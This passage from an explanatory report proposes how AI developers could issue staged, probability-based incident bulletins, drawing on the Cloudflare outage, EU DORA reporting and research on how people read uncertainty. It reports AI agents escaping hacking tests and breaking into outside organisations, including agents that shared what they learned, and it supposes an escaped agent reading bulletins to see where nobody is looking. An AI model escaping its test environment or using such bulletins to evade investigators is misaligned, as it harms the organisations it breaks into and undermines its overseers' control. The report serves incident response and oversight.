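The cause mattered to customers during the outage because a company could get its website back by sending visitors around Cloudflare, but would then lose Cloudflare's protection. This was reasonable during an internal fault but dangerous during an attack. An update at 17:44 said it was safe to turn services back on, so some customers had apparently switched them off.

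Before the fix, Cloudflare never went more than 24 minutes between updates, but in about half a dozen of them it said little except that work was continuing. None included a time for the next one. At 12:37, it could have written: "Many websites are returning errors. The cause may be an attack or a fault in our own systems, and we are investigating both. Going around Cloudflare may restore your site but will remove its protection. We will post again by 1 p.m., even if nothing has changed."

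If the company had said it suspected an attack, it could have caused alarm or encouraged hackers to claim credit. But its mention of unusual traffic raised the same suspicion, and the company didn't tell customers that an internal fault was also possible.

### Staged reports in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It spreads the report on a major computer incident over three stages, so that a company can notify its regulator before it knows the cause:

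| Report | Deadline | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First notification | 4 hours after the company classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Say what has happened and which services and countries it affects |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notification, even if nothing has changed, with an update once normal business resumes | Describe the impact and the response in more detail |
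| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Give the root cause, the solution and the cost |

For example, if a bank notices a problem at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., the first notification is due by 7 p.m. The 24-hour limit does not apply if a company only later recognises an incident as major. The company then has four hours from that decision, so slow classification can still delay the report.

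Numerical criteria leave companies less room for judgment about how serious an incident is. Gomez and colleagues list several, including whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000. Companies must also count incidents with the same root cause together, which makes it harder to overlook a serious problem that appears as a series of small ones. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to count repeated escapes from a test environment together.

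The EU's reporting rules allow for uncertainty. When exact figures aren't available for the first two reports, companies must give estimates where they can, and they mark on the forms whether figures about the impact are actual or estimated. A company can also formally withdraw a false alarm by reclassifying the incident as not major.

During the consultation on these rules, financial companies objected that early reports would take staff away from the response. The European supervisory authorities shortened the forms, allowed more time for the later reports and relaxed weekend deadlines for many companies other than banks. Companies also face duplicate reporting, since a single incident can fall under separate laws on finance, cybersecurity and personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for these reports.

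Waiting a few hours can make a first report much more accurate. A bank that classified the Cloudflare outage as major at 13:30 UTC and notified its regulator immediately might have repeated the statement about unusual traffic. By its 17:30 deadline, it could have named the real cause. But a regulator watching outages at many banks at once would have wanted to hear from them at 13:30, even if they didn't yet know the cause.

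In 2023, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommended reporting in stages to balance the regulator's need for early information with the company's need to bring the incident under control. It also encouraged regulators to seek reports on incidents that have not yet crossed the reporting threshold but are likely to. Companies have to make a forecast to identify such incidents, yet none of DORA's three reports has to include a probability of further harm. The rules that set reporting deadlines for AI incidents in Europe and the United States don't require one either.

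## How the cases compare, and a worked series of updates for an AI incident

AI developers can borrow from fields with far more experience of uncertain warnings. How well a method transfers depends on the data behind it, who makes the estimate and what people can do with it:

| Case | Past data | Speed of change | Who makes the estimate, and their interest in it | What recipients can do | When the truth is known |
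|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Five years of forecast errors | Hours | A public agency that faces blame for false alarms and misses | Prepare or leave | Within days |
| Tornadoes | Decades of warnings | Minutes | A public agency, as above | Take shelter | Within hours |
| Earthquake swarms | Many small earthquakes, few large ones | Days | Government scientists and officials who fear causing panic | Take small precautions | At once if an earthquake strikes, but testing the probabilities takes many swarms |
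| Asteroids | Precise measurements instead of past impacts | Days | Three centres with little stake in the answer | Very little, for most people | Usually within months |
| Live sport | Thousands of games | Seconds | Statisticians and media companies that want an audience | Nothing | Within hours |
| Election night | Few comparable elections | Minutes | News organisations that want an audience | Almost nothing | Within hours or days |
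| Software flaws | More than 300,000 flaws, millions of detected attacks | Daily | An association of response teams and a company that sells faster updates | Repair or disconnect software | After 30 days, except for undetected attacks |
| Outages | Many, but each company mostly sees its own | Minutes | The affected company, which wants to keep its customers | Reroute traffic | Usually within a day |
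| AI incidents | A handful of disclosed cases | Hours | The developer, whose business is at stake | Replace passwords, disconnect systems, stop tests | After weeks or months, or never |

Forecasters in an AI incident have about as little past data as those on an election night, and they have more to lose from their own estimates than most forecasters do. But people can do far more about a stolen password than about an asteroid or a vote count, so an estimate of the risk is more useful to them.

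### What sets AI incidents apart

Hurricane forecasters base their cone on past forecast errors, but there have been too few AI incidents to calculate a range that way or for the public to check a developer's calibration. The developer has to get the range by varying the assumptions or by collecting several people's judgments, and should state in the bulletin which method it used. Developers can still apply the movement test to routine alerts, though skill at judging those may not carry over to a rare emergency.

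Three centres calculated the asteroid's chance of impact from the same public measurements, but an AI developer often holds the only copy of the evidence. Fischer and Presta point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal for dividing up responsibility, Xiyue (2026) notes that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong financial and political reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. This weakens the cost-loss rule, because a developer can pick a threshold that suits itself. There are also no independent calculations to compare unless someone else can see the evidence.

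Xiyue would therefore give an independent evaluator secure access within the first day. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and a trial of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Such protection matters because reports meant for learning need different rules from reports meant for punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical industries and concludes that a single system rarely serves both purposes. In US aviation, NASA runs the voluntary reporting system, and airline staff trust it partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. AI developers might likewise give franker estimates to a body that cannot fine them.

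Astronomers can publish their data without making an impact more likely. According to the same review of reporting systems, sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, but sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries risks. An agent's escape route is often both a hazard and a vulnerability, so developers can't simply copy the astronomers' openness. Xiyue proposes giving exploit details only to people who need them to contain the incident, and requiring that any secrecy be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later.

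AI systems may also act on what a developer publishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had internet access and shared what they learned, so one of them could in principle have read an announcement and warned the others. A log of what investigators know, suspect and have ruled out is useful inside a response team, but if it were public, an escaped agent could learn from it where nobody is looking. Defensive software could also read a bulletin and replace passwords within seconds, which helps if the bulletin is right but causes disruption if it is wrong. In either case, publication changes the risk, which makes the estimate harder to score afterwards.

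Finally, nobody may ever notice the harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone has broken into an organisation, and that it would notice only half of such break-ins. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%, so silence is weak evidence of safety. Unnoticed break-ins also distort calibration. If a forecaster's 30% estimates were exactly right, break-ins would be recorded in only 15% of those cases. Gomez and colleagues add that a threshold is unusable if it depends on data that nobody has.

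A bulletin can go out soon after an incident is detected and still be late. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false police tip only in late September, so a bulletin two hours after detection would still have been about two months late.

### What experiments on wording have found

Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a minimum and maximum, and others also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

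On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal statement of uncertainty. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, and the verbal statement reduced it slightly. Among 1,531 BBC readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly affect trust.

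A bulletin should give both a central estimate and a range, because in one experiment a range on its own reduced trust in the number, but a range next to a central estimate did not. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was. A developer whose range runs from 10% to 60% should therefore also say in words that it knows very little so far. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, which reports randomised trials, suggests that "not very confident" is probably easier to understand than "moderate uncertainty".

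These figures described the present, but a risk estimate is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) covered both kinds of figure in a study of 2,309 people in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly change their trust in the number or its source. A vague statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number. In a study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in the source.

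However, Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which giving a range for future deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. None of these experiments tested a company reporting on its own mistake, or a series of estimates that rises and then falls. They support using ranges, but they don't show how much trust a developer would keep after moving its estimate from 30% to 45% to 2% in three days.

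Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK to translate phrases that the UN's climate panel uses in its reports:

| Phrase | Meaning the panel intends | Median answer | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 0% and 80% |
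| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 20% and 100% |

Some of the extreme answers were probably careless, but other research also finds a wide spread. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, and people read such words as higher probabilities when the event was common. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several older studies and puts "unlikely" at about 20% and "very unlikely" at about 12%. If a developer described a 2% risk as "very unlikely", a typical reader would therefore think it was about six times as high.

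Expressing a probability in words instead of numbers can change people's decisions even when they interpret the words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes gave participants lottery tickets worth either 200 pence or nothing and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. People who were told that a win was "likely", and took this to mean about 75%, asked for 23 pence less than people who were told "75%". The experiment found no clear difference for "unlikely" and involved only gains, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to a small risk of harm.

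Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. For *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering one was "likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64, and more than half the forecasters said 50 or fewer. Members of a response team who use "likely" with each other could also mean different probabilities without noticing.

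Some people will read a bulletin through a chatbot's summary. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research showing that language models translate probability words into numbers much as people do, but that their prior beliefs about the statement distort the result. A model that gives AI break-ins a low prior probability could turn "likely" into a lower number than the developer meant, a risk the developer can reduce by stating the number in the bulletin.

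Eicher and colleagues cite research in which full probability distributions overloaded people and led to poor decisions, while three-point summaries worked better. Giving a central estimate with a low and a high value is consistent with that finding.

### Publish probabilities, alert levels or only verified facts?

The best argument for publishing probabilities is that recipients have different thresholds for acting, whereas an alert level applies one threshold to everybody. Outsiders can also check later how accurate the probabilities were. Developers, like other people who send warnings, have an incentive to use words instead of numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research showing that senders prefer words because vagueness protects their credibility when they turn out to be wrong.

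Decisions rarely require exact likelihoods, which Abraham and colleagues conclude current incident reports can't provide. An estimate can therefore be useful even if critics consider it little more than a guess. For example, if replacing a password is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, a company should do so whether its risk is 1% or 5%. If the estimated range includes the company's threshold, the company knows that its decision depends on what investigators find next.

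Alert levels with advice are faster to understand and more stable. They suit people who have only one decision to make and no time to work out a threshold. Experts can also agree on a level when the data are too poor for a precise figure, as with Abraham and colleagues' phases.

However, publishing only the level hides the judgment behind it, and people attach their own numbers to levels. Ebert and colleagues asked 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts for the chance that someone crossing a steep slope would trigger an avalanche at each of five danger levels. The median answers were 5%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which rise in nearly a straight line, although the scale is meant to rise exponentially. One estimate puts the chance at the middle level at no more than about 1%. The survey accepted only whole percentages, but that can't explain a median answer of 50% for that level.

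Categories can also lose their caveats as they spread. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

The case for waiting until the facts are verified is strongest for claims about causes. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, and Anthropic had to withdraw much of its early explanation of why Claude broke into other companies. Xiyue argues that in the first six hours a developer may be justified in saying only that something anomalous has happened, and should preserve the evidence before its preferred explanation becomes the official one. Early statements may also become evidence in court.

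A developer can estimate the risk before it knows the cause. Waiting for certainty also does harm, mainly to others, as it did while OpenAI held back its warning about the Medicare site. News of an incident usually gets out anyway. Xiyue expects that by the third day employees will be talking and users will be guessing why they have lost access. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

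A developer can combine the best parts of these approaches by publishing the probability early, adding an alert level with advice, and withholding its explanation of the cause until investigators have tested it.

### An invented incident in four bulletins

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Monday, a developer discovers that an agent has escaped from a hacking test and broken into a payroll company. The company's server holds passwords for 50 clients' systems. If the agent copied the passwords to a public website, anyone could use them, even after the developer stopped the agent. This incident and all its numbers are invented.

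Each bulletin estimates the risk that another outside organisation will be compromised within seven days of that bulletin, assuming that no more clients replace their passwords.

The investigators think that if the agent copied all 50 passwords, there is a 55% chance that someone will use at least one of them within a week. If it copied none, there is still a 5% chance of a break-in by another route, such as a second escaped agent. After two hours, they think it is equally likely that the agent did or didn't copy the passwords:

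0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30%

After eight hours, the logs suggest that the agent opened the password file, and the chance that it copied the passwords rises to 80%:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%

By the next morning, the investigators have confirmed the copying, but 42 clients have replaced their passwords. If every password is equally risky and independent of the others, the chance that none of the 50 leads to a break-in is 0.45, and for n remaining passwords it is 0.45^(n/50). The investigators have also found no other escaped agents, so they cut the risk from other routes to 0.5%. The estimate is now

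1 − 0.45^(n/50) × 0.995

which gives 12% for eight passwords and 2% for one.

The ranges come from repeating these calculations with the lowest and highest values the investigators find plausible. For example, they think the chance of someone using at least one of 50 copied passwords could be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

| | 2 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 30% | 45% | 12% | 2% |
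| Range | 10–61% | 20–68% | 6–22% | 1–6% |
| Alert level | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| What changed | An agent entered a server holding 50 clients' passwords. The developer has stopped the test. | Logs suggest that the agent opened the password file. | The agent did copy the passwords, but 42 clients have replaced theirs. No other agent escaped, as far as investigators can tell. | 49 clients have replaced their passwords. |
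| Still unchecked | Whether the agent copied the passwords, and whether other agents escaped | Whether anyone has used the passwords, and most other agents' logs | Login records at 31 clients | Login records at six clients, including one that has not replied |
| Advice to clients | Replace the passwords and watch for unfamiliar logins. | Do the same today, or disconnect the affected system. | The remaining eight should disconnect until they have new passwords. Everyone should keep watching logins. | The last client should disconnect. Others should keep watching until the alert ends. |
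| Next update | Monday, 4 p.m. | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Thursday, 8 a.m., or sooner if there is another break-in | Friday, 8 a.m. |

The estimate fell from 45% to 12% because clients replaced their passwords, not because the earlier bulletin was a false alarm. If no client had done so, the estimate would have risen to 55% once investigators confirmed the copying. The Tuesday bulletin should explain this, because otherwise the clients that acted could conclude that they hadn't needed to.

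Because the seven days start again with every bulletin, the estimate doesn't fall merely because time has passed. But this means the four bulletins describe slightly different events, so the movement test doesn't strictly apply to them. The developer should also keep a private series of estimates for one fixed week, so that it can test itself later. The published estimate leaves out break-ins that have already happened, so the bulletin has to cover those separately. Otherwise, a reader could take "2%" to mean that the clients are almost certainly safe, when six of them haven't finished checking whether someone got in on Monday.

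### Raising the alert quickly and lowering it slowly

The developer raises the alert as soon as one estimate reaches 20%, and lowers it only after two consecutive bulletins below 10%. Thermostats use a similar gap between two temperatures to avoid switching the heating on and off every few minutes. Eight invented daily estimates show the effect:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
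| Estimate | 18% | 22% | 19% | 21% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| One threshold at 20% | Normal | Raised | Normal | Raised | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Separate thresholds | Normal | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised | Normal |

With one threshold, the alert level changes four times in four days, although the risk hardly moves. Using separate thresholds reduces this to two changes in the whole week, but adds four days on alert.

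The martingale property explains why the gap helps. For a fixed event, a sound estimate of 19% has up to a 95% chance of returning to 20% (19 ÷ 20), so a developer that lowered the alert at 19% would probably have to raise it again. The chance is at most 50% at 10%, and at most 10% at 2%.

In the payroll incident, a single 20% threshold would have ended the alert on Tuesday morning, when eight clients were still exposed. The separate thresholds keep the alert in place until at least Friday, because Thursday's 2% is only the first estimate below 10%. Suppose watching logins halves the risk and costs each client $1,000 a day, or $50,000 a day for all 50. At an estimate of 12% a week, the daily risk is about 1.8%, so another day of watching is worthwhile if a break-in would cost more than about $5.5 million. At 2% a week, a break-in would have to cost more than about $35 million to justify another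 day.

The last day is therefore hard to justify by its direct benefits. It mainly guards against a mistake in Thursday's bulletin. The developer could reduce the delay by issuing the second bulletin on Thursday afternoon, but only if investigators had checked something new by then. The developer could also let clients stop watching once they have replaced their passwords and checked their records, while keeping the alert for the rest.

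The 20% and 10% thresholds are examples. Developers, regulators and likely victims should agree on the real ones before an incident, when nobody knows which threshold would suit the developer best.

### Versions for regulators and the public

Xiyue suggests telling the public whether the developer has paused access, why it is investigating, who is conducting the review and when the next update will come. With the risk estimate and advice added, the public version of the eight-hour bulletin could read:

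> This morning we found that an AI agent had escaped from one of our security tests and broken into a payroll company. We have stopped the test. The agent may have copied passwords to the systems of 50 of the company's clients. If none of them replaces its passwords, we think there is a 45% chance that another organisation will be broken into within seven days. We are not very confident in this figure, and it could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 68%. We have asked all 50 clients to replace their passwords today. You don't need to change your own passwords. If your employer is affected, it will tell you what to do. An outside team is reviewing the evidence with us. We will post again at 8 a.m. tomorrow, even if nothing has changed.

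The regulator's version needs enough detail for someone to challenge the estimate:

> Based on a log entry from 3:12 a.m., we estimate an 80% chance (60% to 90%) that the agent copied the passwords. One of our four investigators thinks a routine backup caused this entry. If the passwords were copied, we estimate a 55% chance (30% to 75%) that someone will use at least one within seven days. This figure is a judgment, because we know of only a few similar cases. Separately, we estimate a 5% chance that someone has already used one of the passwords. We have checked the logs of 60 of the 400 agents in the test. Our head of security stopped all similar tests at 9:10 a.m. and will decide whether to restart them. The secure annex names the 50 clients and describes the flaw that let the agent out.

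The public version leaves out the clients' names, the flaw and the number of logs still unchecked, because these could help an attacker or an agent that is still running. It gives the same estimate, range and alert level as the regulator's copy. If the regulator's copy gave a higher figure and someone leaked it, the public would have good reason to distrust every later bulletin.

The 50 clients need their own version of the update, and they should get it first. The 45% is the chance that at least one of them is broken into, through the stolen passwords or another route. A single client's risk from its stolen password is only about 1.3%, but replacing the password takes so little effort that each client should still do it.

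By Thursday, the published estimate has fallen to 2%, but the risk to the client that has not replied has risen to about 1.6%, because investigators now know that the agent copied that client's password. This client is the only organisation that still needs to act, so someone should keep phoning it. A public bulletin that reported only the falling estimate would give it false reassurance.
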